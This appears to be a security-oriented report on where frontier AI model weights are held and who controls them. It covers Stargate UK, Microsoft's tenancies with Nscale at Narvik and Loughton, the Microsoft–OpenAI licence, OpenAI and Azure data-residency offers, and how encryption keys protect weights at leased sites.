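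In July the Guardian raised doubts about whether the project had been real. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the launch. 고 gives a fuller account, in Korean, for the news agency Newspim in *오픈AI '스타게이트 UK' 실체 논란…가디언 "300억파운드 투자 상당 부분 가상*. The Guardian had used freedom-of-information requests and interviews with people who knew the project. Its documents showed no formal meeting between the local authority and either OpenAI or Nscale. The only recorded site visit was by Nvidia, in February 2026, five months after the launch. One unnamed person told the newspaper that the government had wanted a big announcement and had asked Nscale and OpenAI to take part.

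Documents from the National Energy System Operator, which plans Britain's electricity network, showed that the proposed site had no grid connection. The developers had submitted a plan to supply their own power, but the operator redacted the details. The existing data centre at Cobalt Park has electricity, so the missing connection must be for land where new buildings would go. It would not have stopped Nscale from renting space in the existing halls.

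OpenAI did not answer the question about visits and repeated its April statement. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the trip included a meeting with council officials. The government said the wider "AI growth zone", the area of north-east England where it is encouraging data centres, was on track, with more than 400 MW running from 2028 and 1.1 GW eventually.

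The government's reply was about the growth zone, which can succeed without OpenAI, so construction there doesn't show that Stargate UK has restarted. Ministers had said the zone would attract £30 billion, but reportedly only £10 billion was confirmed, and it came from the investment firm Blackstone for a separate data centre that is still going ahead. The government said the other £20 billion was roughly what it would cost to build out the site to 1.1 GW. It had counted a cost estimate as expected investment, which the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption criticised as misleading to local people.

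The lack of a recorded visit is not conclusive, since OpenAI's staff could have looked at the site without telling the council, or relied on Nscale's surveys. But a company about to install its most valuable files in a building would normally inspect the doors, cable routes and landlord's procedures first, and OpenAI probably never reached that stage at Cobalt Park.

Stan's article also mentions a scaffolding yard where an earlier investigation had found no sign of construction. IBTimes UK places that yard at Loughton, a site planned for Microsoft that was never part of Stargate UK.

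### How to tell a plan from a tenancy

Little has changed since the summer. In October IBTimes UK wrote that OpenAI had not taken up the Nvidia GPUs and still said it was exploring the project. It also wrote that Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at a separate Nscale site in west London. IBTimes UK does not link that deal to OpenAI's plans, though west London could have been one of OpenAI's intended sites, since OpenAI named only one of them. Even if the capacity was once meant for OpenAI, a Google tenancy there would not be evidence about OpenAI's weights.

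The government has since tried to address one obstacle to building in Britain, the wait for a grid connection. The help in its Data Centre Covenant may shorten that wait and, in exceptional cases, includes temporary generation on site. But the Covenant does not promise the cheaper electricity that OpenAI asked for, and The Legal 500 explains that data centres that want the help must pay their fair share of energy costs. The government has not yet defined which data centres are "strategic" enough to qualify, and OpenAI has not announced a restart.

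Based on the published record, OpenAI would not have owned the site and very probably would not have owned the GPUs. It would have been a customer of Nscale, which might itself have been a tenant in someone else's building. No public record shows that OpenAI placed its model weights at a Stargate UK site, or that any such site opened.

A tenant has to pay for a stated amount of capacity at a known place for a fixed period. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reportedly signed a six-year contract with Nscale for capacity at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*).

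| | OpenAI, Stargate UK | Anthropic, Monarch |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "will explore offtake" | contract reportedly signed |
| Amount | up to 8,000 GPUs, no minimum | 460 MW |
| Period | not given | six years |
| Value | not given | $45 billion |
| Site | several, one named | one, named |

A press report of a contract is second-hand, but an assessor can check it against Nscale's prospectus. For a site in Britain, the assessor can also look for a planning application on the council's public register and ask the developer for its grid connection offer. A project with neither of these, and no existing data hall to move into, cannot hold anyone's model weights soon, even if a customer has signed a contract.

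A signed contract doesn't show that model weights are present at a site. Microsoft had a contract at Loughton and ended it before the data centre was finished. An assessor who has confirmed a tenancy should therefore ask when the customer accepted its first working machines, because the customer could not have loaded a model there before then.

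## Microsoft as a tenant in Nscale's British and Norwegian sites

Microsoft has two contracts with Nscale for GPUs at Narvik. It had a third at Loughton, in Essex, but ended it before the data centre was finished. Hent, the contractor at Narvik, plans to finish the buildings there in 2027, so the Narvik contracts are mainly evidence about who will control model weights once the buildings open.

### The Narvik contracts

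Microsoft became a customer at Narvik in September 2025, when it signed a multi-year agreement with the joint venture of Nscale and Aker that then owned the site. Press coverage in April 2026 nevertheless presented Microsoft as OpenAI's replacement there. The October release from Nscale (2025), which announced a larger Microsoft deal, put the September order at about 52,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) put the order's value at $6.2 billion.

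The second contract, of 14 April 2026, covers more than 30,000 of the newer Rubin GPUs for 2027. Bloomberg described these as additional, so Microsoft should have more than 82,000 GPUs at Narvik if the first order is unchanged.

That would probably fill the campus. Nscale planned about 2.17 kW for each GB300 at Loughton, and at the same rate the first Narvik order needs:

$$52{,}000 \times 2.17\ \text{kW} \approx 113\ \text{MW}$$

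This is almost exactly half of the planned 230 MW. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the capacity and that Microsoft took the share earmarked for OpenAI. If so, Microsoft has booked both halves, and anyone who wants to rent directly from Nscale would have to wait for the 290 MW that the partners hoped to add.

In the April release, Nscale called the expanded project "solely managed by Nscale". The phrase refers to the end of the joint venture with Aker and doesn't show that Nscale's staff will administer Microsoft's machines. It is also out of date for the building, since Nordscale will manage the facilities.

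Microsoft's contracts with Nscale run until December 2033, according to Nscale's prospectus as reported in ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*, which relays Reuters. The statements of work, signed between September 2025 and April 2026, are worth up to $43.8 billion before any extensions. This figure covers all of Microsoft's sites with Nscale, and the article does not break it down by site.

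Nscale's contracts with all customers total about $103 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft pulls out of UK data centre deal with Nscale*. Rijo mistakenly attributed the full $103.4 billion to Microsoft and Anthropic. Microsoft's $43.8 billion and Anthropic's $44.6 billion add up to $88.4 billion, or 85% of the total, which matches the share that The Business Times took from the September filing. The $43.8 billion figure therefore dates from before the reports of Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton and probably still includes that site.

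Nscale may struggle to pay for everything it has promised for 2027, when the Rubin GPUs are due at Narvik. Sen's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract* reported that the company needs more financing to meet those commitments after a large chip order for Anthropic. The planned IPO could supply some of the money, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO* reported in November that executives were considering postponing it until next year.

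### Why Microsoft left Loughton

Microsoft was to have the whole data centre at Loughton. Nscale had bought the site and planned a 50 MW facility, expandable to 90 MW, with about 23,000 GB300 GPUs. In its October 2025 release, Nscale set the start for the first quarter of 2027 and said the GPUs would power Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Orru's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues* gives the end of 2026 as the expected opening. Both dates could be right if Nscale meant to open the building before Microsoft's service began.

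The Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had recently terminated the agreement. The newspaper gave no reason, and Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters. Orru, in the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to power supply problems. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s, at least three years after Microsoft was due to start using it.

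A Microsoft spokesperson told the Journal that the decision concerned a single site and that the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at alternative power sources there, as well as at other British sites. It said the "unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts". If the shortage extends across London, it could also delay other sites that Nscale develops around the capital.

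So far the evidence supports Nscale's claim about its existing contracts. Microsoft also declined an option to expand in Texas. National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips* had described that expansion as a 700 MW second phase from late 2027. But the source quoted by ServerNews said Microsoft had declined months earlier, before Nscale filed for its listing in September, and that the original Texas contract continues. There is no report of Microsoft reducing its orders at Narvik.

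Microsoft had no machines or disks at Loughton when it withdrew. If a tenant left a working site, the security of its weights would depend on who removed the disks and who confirmed that they were blank. Nscale has not named a new customer for Loughton, so nobody is known to be planning to hold weights there. Microsoft also runs Azure from its own data centres in Britain, and its withdrawal from Loughton is no evidence about which models run in those.

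### What a cloud company rents from a neocloud

A cloud company that needs more capacity can rent space, power and cooling and bring its own servers. The landlord's staff then have little reason to touch the machines, except to carry out repairs on request. In a bare-metal rental, the neocloud buys, installs, cables and tests the servers, then hands them over. The tenant typically wipes the disks, installs its own operating system and connects the servers to the software that runs the rest of its cloud. In a managed cluster, the neocloud also runs the cluster software and administers the system that the customer logs in to.

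These arrangements can be layered. According to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025), Ionic Digital leases the full 234 MW of its Texas site to Nscale for ten years. Nscale fills the site with its own GPUs and rents them to Microsoft, so it is both Ionic Digital's tenant and Microsoft's supplier. At Narvik, Nscale owns the site, so Microsoft has no outside landlord to deal with.

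The price of the first Narvik contract rules out a rental of space alone. In May 2026 Nscale put the banks' optional loan for a further 115 MW at $790 million, or about $6.9 million per megawatt, probably for buildings, power and cooling. For 113 MW that makes:

$$113\ \text{MW} \times \$6.9\ \text{million per MW} \approx \$0.8\ \text{billion}$$

Even if the buildings cost twice that, they would account for only about a quarter of Microsoft's $6.2 billion. Running 113 MW all year costs about $35 million at the 3 to 4 US cents per kWh that Nscale reportedly pays, so Microsoft must be paying mainly for the GPUs.

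It is harder to tell whether Microsoft is renting bare metal or a managed cluster. National Technology News wrote that Nscale would "supply and operate" the GPUs, which, taken literally, would give Nscale's staff a role in running the machines. According to ServerNews, the prospectus calls the contracts statements of work, a service-agreement term that fits either arrangement. ServerNews adds that Nscale's long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. None of these descriptions specifies who installs the software.

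Bare metal is still much the more likely arrangement. Thousands of customers share Azure's machines, and Microsoft needs to run its own software on them to keep customers separate, measure their use and apply its security rules. It could hardly do that on a cluster that Nscale administered. "Operate" probably refers to physical work, such as replacing failed parts and keeping the network and cooling running. But this is an inference from how Azure works, and an assessor should confirm it in the statement of work for Narvik, because if Nscale managed the cluster, its engineers could ordinarily copy the weights.

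### How OpenAI became Microsoft's customer at Narvik

OpenAI's commitment to Narvik was always weaker than the Stargate name suggested. In the July 2025 release, Nscale wrote only that OpenAI welcomed "the opportunity" to be a first customer and could take more capacity later. The release gave no amount, price or start date for OpenAI's share.

In April 2026, OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it already did in other countries. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at the campus but had not reached an agreement with Nscale.

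The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI described where it expects to get computing power and Bloomberg described a contract that OpenAI never signed. But OpenAI's wording suggests more continuity than the facts support, because the original release did not mention Microsoft and presented OpenAI as a direct customer of the site.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed a contract for OpenAI to use capacity at Narvik, so OpenAI's use of the site is best treated as an intention for now. Two outlets that relayed the same CNBC report differed. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* says that OpenAI "will now lease the capacity through Microsoft", whereas Digital Today wrote that OpenAI was still discussing it. In its statement to ITPro, OpenAI referred to Norway but not to Narvik, and Microsoft has other data centres in the country.

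Techzine gave cost as the reason for the change, which is plausible given an earlier agreement. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published in October 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion in Azure services. Renting Narvik's GPUs from Microsoft could count towards that sum, while renting them from Nscale would have been an extra expense. OpenAI was also reducing its plans overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reported that OpenAI's infrastructure promises had fallen from $1.4 trillion to a forecast of about $600 billion.

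### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's models

Microsoft is more than OpenAI's cloud supplier. It also has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, or IP, and this licence covers model weights.

Microsoft and OpenAI published the main terms of their agreement on 28 October 2025. The terms divide OpenAI's technology into two classes, and Microsoft's rights to each end at different times. "Research IP" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and it includes models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to research IP last until 2030 or until a panel verifies that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. Apart from models intended only for research or internal use, research IP excludes model architecture, model weights, the code for inference and for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model),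 and IP related to data-centre hardware and software (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, and its licence to models and products runs through 2032.

Microsoft therefore has rights to the weights of models that OpenAI has released, and to the code needed to run and retrain them. A model that OpenAI keeps for internal use appears to fall under research IP, weights included, so Microsoft's rights to it would end earlier. The published summary does not clearly separate the two classes, and Lockwood also found the distinction unclear. For instance, the summary does not explain what happens when OpenAI uses a model internally for months and then releases it.

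The licence lets Microsoft do more than sell access to OpenAI's models. Under OpenAI's published version of the terms, Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. Those limits would be pointless unless Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to build its own models.

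On 27 April 2026, less than two weeks after the news from Narvik, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement. The licence still runs through 2032, but Microsoft (2026) describes it as "non-exclusive", so OpenAI may now license the same technology to others. OpenAI may also serve all its products from any cloud, whereas the October terms had tied to Azure any API products (models that developers call from their own software) that it built with other companies. Its products will still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. More companies could therefore hold OpenAI's weights in Europe, and Microsoft keeps its own right to use them.

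The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft also keeps its 27% stake in OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to the weights come from the licence rather than the stake.

Microsoft very probably has copies of OpenAI's model weights, although the published terms do not state that OpenAI has delivered any. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as part of Azure and runs them on its own machines, which it cannot do without the weights. A licence to inference and fine-tuning code would also be of little use without them. The terms leave open how many copies Microsoft may make, in which countries it may keep them and whether it must tell OpenAI where they are.

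### Custody with Microsoft between OpenAI and Nscale

If OpenAI's models run at Narvik, OpenAI will own the weights, Microsoft will rent the machines and hold a licence to the models, and Nscale will own the building and very probably the GPUs. How much OpenAI controls will depend on whether it rents machines from Microsoft for its own products, such as ChatGPT, or Microsoft sells the models to Azure customers under its licence. The table compares both cases with the direct rental that OpenAI once discussed. It assumes bare-metal servers and the usual division of work, because the companies have not published how they divide it.

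| | OpenAI rents from Nscale | OpenAI rents from Microsoft | Microsoft sells the models itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the contract with Nscale | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Installs the model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Has administrator access | OpenAI | Microsoft; OpenAI on the machines it rents | Microsoft |
| Can delete the copy at Narvik | OpenAI | OpenAI or Microsoft | Microsoft |

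If OpenAI had rented directly at Narvik, Microsoft would still have had OpenAI's released models, because the licence applies wherever OpenAI rents computers. Microsoft would have had copies in its own data centres but no access to the one at Narvik. By going through Microsoft, OpenAI gives up sole control of the Narvik copy, and if Microsoft sells the models itself, OpenAI may have no staff or accounts on those machines.

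The change matters more for a model that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI could have run such a model on machines rented from Nscale without any other company administering the servers. If it rented the machines from Microsoft instead, it would have to rely on technical barriers, such as encryption with keys that only OpenAI can release, or on Microsoft's promise not to access the model.

OpenAI also loses its direct dealings with Nscale. As a tenant, it could have negotiated the right to inspect the halls, approve the technicians and be told immediately of a break-in, but as Microsoft's customer it has these rights only if Microsoft obtained them from Nscale and passed them on. If Nscale found that someone had tampered with a server's management controller, it would tell Microsoft, and OpenAI would learn of it only if its contract with Microsoft required that.

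Microsoft may get better terms from Nscale than OpenAI could have. Its contracts make up about 42% of the total contract value Nscale reported in September, and Microsoft has long experience of securing data centres, including rented ones. OpenAI might reasonably prefer a site that Microsoft's security staff have checked to one it had to check itself.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, but its statements of work with Nscale run until December 2033. Unless the companies extend the licence, Microsoft could spend up to a year renting GPUs from Nscale without a licence of its own to run OpenAI's models on them. It would presumably have to delete its copies of the models, but the published terms do not set a deadline or give OpenAI a way to check.

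Microsoft's tenancy does not by itself mean that OpenAI's weights will be at Narvik. In the April release, Jon Tinter, who runs business development at Microsoft, said the capacity was for "Microsoft customers" and mentioned growing demand across Europe. Microsoft could meet that demand with its own models or another developer's, or rent the GPUs to customers who bring their own models. An assessor would have to ask Microsoft which models it runs there, because Nscale is a landlord with no accounts on the servers and may not know.

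## Whether data residency offers put weights in the country

In late November 2026, OpenAI offered British customers storage in the UK but not processing there. Customers who chose its European region, which covers the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, could get both within that region. The European offer puts model weights somewhere in the region but doesn't specify the country. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models separately through Azure, under its own licence, and offers some older ones with processing in Britain or Norway.

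### Storage, processing and weights

A seller could promise to store a customer's data in a region (data residency), to process it there (inference residency), or to keep the model's weights there. Buyers and journalists often confuse storage with processing. In November 2025 VentureBeat listed ten places, including Britain, where ChatGPT customers could have their data "processed", then explained that the offer covered only stored data.

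OpenAI's offer to store data in Britain is no evidence either way about whether it has model weights there. Data can be stored in one country while the model is in another, and OpenAI can process requests in Britain without having promised to.

A promise to process requests in a region implies that at least one complete copy of the weights is there. But the provider can delete that copy as soon as it stops processing requests there. The copy can also be anywhere in the region. OpenAI's European region covers 31 countries, so a single cluster in Sweden would be enough to keep its promise to a customer in Portugal.

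A promise about the weights could mean that a complete copy stays in the country, so that the service could keep running if links abroad were cut. It could also mean that no copy leaves the country, which an American developer could hardly promise for a model it also runs at home. OpenAI and Microsoft make neither promise in their published residency documents. OpenAI defines residency by "customer content", which covers what users put into the service and get out of it but not the weights.

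### What OpenAI offers in Britain and the EEA

OpenAI added its offers in stages, which OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) records in a series of dated updates.

| Date | Customers | New offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | API | processing in Europe |
| 5 February 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | storage in Europe |
| 27 October 2025 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | storage in Britain and eight other countries |
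| 16 January 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | processing on GPUs in Europe or the US |

The United Arab Emirates, one of the eight other countries in October 2025, has since overtaken Britain. In August 2026, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that OpenAI had begun to offer processing there as the first parts of Stargate UAE came online. The timing suggests that OpenAI offers local processing once it has a large local data centre, which Stargate UK might have given it in Britain, though OpenAI has not given that as the reason. The British storage offer, which OpenAI launched alongside an agreement with the Ministry of Justice, never depended on Stargate UK, and LLMBase described the two as separate.

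OpenAI lists Britain as a region where its API offers data storage but not processing. In such regions, it "may also process and temporarily store Customer Content outside of the Region", so a British customer's text can leave the country and be stored abroad temporarily. OpenAI's contractor Cloudflare also decrypts requests inside the chosen region, but OpenAI commits to this only for its American and European API addresses.

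A customer outside the US needs OpenAI's approval for data residency and must accept one of several settings that limit what OpenAI keeps in its abuse-monitoring logs. Without these settings, prompts and answers stay in the logs for up to 30 days. Residency adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. It doesn't cover "system data", such as account details, billing and usage statistics. If OpenAI's scanner flags an uploaded image as possible child abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

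OpenAI offers two of its newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, with residency only in the US and Europe, so a British customer cannot even store data in the UK when using them. It is unclear whether OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra with European residency. OpenAI includes Astra among the models eligible for residency on its main API services, but omits it from a list of models that support European residency with standard processing, and excludes its faster modes in Europe. A European buyer should get written confirmation before assuming that Astra's weights are in the region.

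According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, as it stood on 26 November, customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organisations and universities, can have GPU processing in the EEA and Switzerland, the US or the UAE, but only if they also store their data in the same region. A British organisation can therefore store its data in the UK only if it lets OpenAI process requests anywhere. To guarantee processing in the European region, it must store its data there too.

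Even with inference residency, some non-GPU processing may happen elsewhere, including extracting text from a PDF and routing requests. This matters for confidentiality, but the GPU work on the customer's requests stays in the region, so the conclusion about weights still holds. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, API customers can have both GPU and other processing done in Europe on supported services.

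Several exceptions could catch a buyer who has read only the list of regions:

- Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's AWS Marketplace can store data in any listed region but can get inference residency only in the US.
- A change to the inference setting applies to new conversations, so old ones may continue under the previous arrangement.
- Beta features and GPTs built by third parties are not eligible, and outside apps and web-search providers follow their own terms.
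- ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, has no inference residency at all. OpenAI also keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the US for a limited time, as OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explained in August.

An administrator can see a "Data Residency Region" in the workspace settings and, if OpenAI has configured one, a separate "Inference Residency Region". If only the data region appears, OpenAI has promised to store data there but not to run inference there.

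These terms also change quickly. On 30 October, OpenAI wrote in its help article that inference residency "guarantees" GPU execution in the region. Four weeks later it had changed the verb to "keeps", although it still used "ensure" elsewhere in the article. It had also added the Amazon exception and removed the web version of Codex, its coding tool, from the list of unsupported features. The change of verb probably doesn't reflect a change in how OpenAI runs the service, but such edits make a help article a poor substitute for a contract, and an assessor should save a dated copy.

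### OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud

A customer who buys an OpenAI model from Azure usually creates a "deployment" in a named region, such as UK South or Norway East, and chooses its type. Stored data stays in the chosen geography with every type, but where Microsoft processes the requests depends on the type, so the customer can't tell from the region's name alone where the weights are.

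| Deployment type | Where Microsoft may process a request | Where the weights must be |
|---|---|---|
| Global | any Azure region that has the model | somewhere in the world |
| EU data zone | any region in the zone | somewhere in the zone |
| Single region | the chosen region or its geography | in that country, for Britain and Norway |

The term "single region" has become slightly misleading. In June, Microsoft described processing "in the deployment region", but Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, quotes wording from August under which Microsoft may move requests between regions of the same geography. A request sent to UK South could therefore run in UK West, which is also in Britain. Hamamoto works for a company that sells AI services, but he quotes Microsoft's documents at length and gives the date he read each one.

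The EU data zone also includes countries outside the EU. When Microsoft first announced it, the zone covered only EU member states. By May 2026 it included Azure regions in nine countries, among them Norway and Switzerland but not Britain, and Microsoft reserved the right to add others without notice. Microsoft's documents are inconsistent, however. Its June table of regional availability still limited the zone to "any EU member nation" but listed Norway East under it. The list of nine countries is more specific and consistent with the Norway East listing, so it is probably right, but a Norwegian buyer should ask Microsoft to confirm it.

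In June 2026, Microsoft offered the following language models to customers who pay by the token (the fragment of text that a model reads or writes):

| Azure region | Single-region deployment | Newest model in the EU data zone |
|---|---|---|
| UK South | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini | not in the zone |
| Norway East | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
| France Central | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Sweden Central | several, up to GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |

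The single-region column is the best public evidence that OpenAI's weights have been in Britain and Norway. Microsoft could not process GPT-4o requests in either country without a copy of the model there. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a security reviewer is likely to care more about the newest models.

The data-zone column lists the regions where a customer can create a deployment, which may not be where Microsoft processes the requests. GPT-5.5 appears under Norway East, for example, but Microsoft may process requests to a deployment created there in Poland or Spain. Hamamoto found that the Asian tables work the same way. UK South and Norway East also both offered GPT-5.4 as a global deployment, which Microsoft could do without having a copy of the model in either country.

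Newer models may still be available within the country to customers who reserve capacity, an option Microsoft calls Regional Provisioned. Hamamoto found that single-region customers in Japan East could use only two chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, if they paid by the token, but could use models up to GPT-5.4 if they reserved capacity. Britain and Norway could have a similar gap, so an assessor needs to check the current reserved-capacity table for both before concluding that a model is unavailable there.

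The newest models tend to reach global deployments first. In July Microsoft launched the GPT-5.6 models in global and data-zone deployments for customers who pay by the token. *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, a catalogue from the reseller EUrouter, lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through the EU data zone. This listing is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own table, but if it is correct, the weights of both models are on machines somewhere in the zone.

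### How to judge an offer

An assessor can settle most cases in four steps.

1. Read the exceptions before the promise. The offer has to cover inference, GPU execution or processing, because a promise about data "at rest" has no bearing on weights. It also has to apply to the plan, feature and sales channel that the customer is using.

2. Check the exact model against the region table, including the deployment type and the legend. Microsoft supplied a good example in March with a table for its "prompts" feature. GPT-4.1 mini appeared as generally available in Norway, but in brackets, which according to the legend meant that the feature used an Azure OpenAI service in another region. A reader who skipped the legend would have placed the weights in the wrong country.

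3. Ask where requests go when the region is full or out of service. Microsoft warns that an outage in the primary region affects all traffic routed there under global and data-zone standard deployments. Customers often build their own backup for that reason, and a backup of the global type can send requests anywhere. Administrators can block a deployment type with Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing rules on an account, and Hamamoto recommends this over a written instruction to staff. But such a block probably wouldn't stop "instant access", a preview feature that needs no deployment and may use any Azure region.

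4. Ask for the contract clause. It should name the model and the country, require all GPU execution on the customer's content to happen there, cover backup capacity, and set a notice period for changes. If the buyer also wants a copy of the weights to stay in the country, that needs a clause of its own.

The third step also applies to OpenAI's API. A developer can choose Europe for a single request by sending it to the European web address, but if the same code later sends a request to the ordinary address, OpenAI may process it anywhere. The mistake may be hard to find afterwards. In *Data Residency & Latency Effect?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said they knew of no way to tell which region had handled a request unless the customer had specified it in advance. The developer who started the thread had used a regional address without the right set-up and received an error,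 which is safer than having a request processed abroad unnoticed.

### A British ministry and a Norwegian bank

Suppose a British ministry and a Norwegian bank want to use GPT-6.1 Sol and need to know whether its weights will be in their own country. The table shows what each could conclude from the published offers.

| Way of buying | Ministry: weights must be | Bank: weights must be |
|---|---|---|
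| OpenAI API, region that includes the buyer's country | no offer for this model | in the EEA or Switzerland |
| OpenAI API, European region | in the EEA or Switzerland | in the EEA or Switzerland |
| Azure, global | anywhere | anywhere |
| Azure, EU data zone | in the zone, so outside Britain | in the zone, perhaps in Norway |
| Azure, single region | in Britain, if the current table lists the model | in Norway, if the current table lists the model |

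OpenAI's British storage offer doesn't cover processing, and it excludes the model the ministry wants. The ministry could choose an older model with UK storage, but it would then know only where its documents are, not where the model is. If it chose OpenAI's European region instead, it would know that the weights are abroad, within a group of countries that doesn't include Britain.

Azure's data zone gives the ministry much the same result. Because UK South is not in the zone, the ministry would have to create the deployment in a region such as Sweden Central, and its stored data would leave Britain too. Only a single-region deployment in UK South would put the weights in Britain. Microsoft's June tables are too old to show whether it offers GPT-6.1 Sol that way, so the ministry would have to check the current tables for both payment types. If neither table lists the model, the ministry could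 get such a deployment only through a privately negotiated contract.

The bank can buy regional processing more easily, but it can be less sure where the weights are. OpenAI's API offers GPT-6.1 Sol in the European region, in standard, batch and faster modes. EUrouter's catalogue suggests the bank could also buy the model through Azure in the EU data zone. Either way, the weights must be in a region that includes Norway, but nothing requires a copy in Norway itself. That may be enough for data protection, since the same EU privacy rules apply across the EEA. But the bank still couldn't tell its regulator whether the model could keep running in Norway, and it wouldn't know which country's courts could order someone to hand over the weights.

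For the third step, the bank should set up an OpenAI project fixed to Europe instead of choosing a region for each request, and make sure its backup isn't a global Azure deployment. For the fourth step, it should ask for Norway by name. If Microsoft or OpenAI will promise only "Europe" or "the EU data zone", the bank should record that answer and not write "Norway" in its risk assessment.

### Which building serves a region

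OpenAI's residency documents do not list the data centres used for its European region or the companies that run them. OpenAI could use its own machines, Microsoft's or another cloud company's, and could change supplier without breaking its residency promise. An assessor can establish from the published offer that GPT-6.1 Sol's weights are in the EEA or Switzerland, but not who has administrator access to them.

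Azure's region names are more precise but still don't identify a building. Microsoft has not said whether the capacity it rents from Nscale at Narvik will belong to Norway East, to another region or to no named region. Narvik is about 1,000 km from Oslo, where Norway East is based, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second:

$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}000\ \text{km}}{200{,}000\ \text{km/s}} = 10\ \text{ms}$$

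A 10-millisecond round trip is several times longer than Microsoft normally allows between data centres that back each other up within one region, so Narvik would be an unusual part of Norway East. But the delay is negligible for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer. Microsoft could send requests from Norway East to Narvik without customers noticing, if it counts both as the same region or geography.

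Microsoft could also reserve Narvik for data-zone and global traffic. A Norwegian bank with a single-region deployment in Norway East might then never use the GPUs at Narvik, even though a German company with a data-zone deployment might. The bank would need to ask Microsoft which buildings may process its requests. A reviewer of the Narvik site would need to ask which deployment types Microsoft will serve from there, and with which models.

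## Who holds the keys and administrator access

No known public document identifies who will hold the encryption keys for model weights at Narvik. Microsoft will very probably have administrator access to the servers it rents there. Nscale and Nordscale Operations will manage the halls for Microsoft and will have physical access. What each company could do with a model depends on how the model's weights move through the site and on controls that the companies have not described.

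### One copy of the weights, from arrival to disposal

Suppose a model's owner sends a copy to a leased site. A careful owner encrypts the file first, using a data key, which is a random number of typically 256 bits. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves a separate key service. With $W$ for the weights, $K$ for the data key and $M$ for the master key:

$$C = E_K(W) \qquad K' = E_M(K)$$

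The site receives the encrypted file $C$ and the encrypted data key $K'$. Both are useless without the master key, so the owner can move terabytes of encrypted data freely while guarding only that small key.

The sender usually also encrypts the connection used for the transfer. That encryption ends at the receiving server, so if the sender relied on it alone, whoever administers that server could read the file. *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, an entry by the reseller Computacenter in the British government's catalogue of cloud services, says that Nscale's British cloud encrypts its connections. But Computacenter answers "No" to the catalogue's question about post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. If only the connection was encrypted, someone who recorded a transfer today might be able to read it one day, though the model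 would probably be obsolete by then.

The protection of a stored file depends on whether the owner encrypted the file itself or only the disk. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but a running server delivers readable data to any program with the right permissions. If the file itself is encrypted, a storage administrator can copy $C$ but not read it. Storage also tends to create more copies, and a forgotten copy of a readable file is as useful to a thief as the original. Computacenter includes model weights among the things customers can back up on Nscale's service. Nscale tells users of its virtual machines to take a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, before deleting a machine if they want to keep the disk's contents.

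To load the model, the server sends $K'$ to the key service, which checks that the server is entitled to the key and returns $K$. The server now has the data key in memory, and a key is much easier to smuggle out than a model. A 10 Mbit/s cap on outbound traffic would hold up a one-terabyte model for days, but not a key:

$$\frac{256\ \text{bits}}{10{,}000{,}000\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 0.00003\ \text{s}$$

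The cap therefore gives no protection against someone who already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a discarded disk, and needs only the key.

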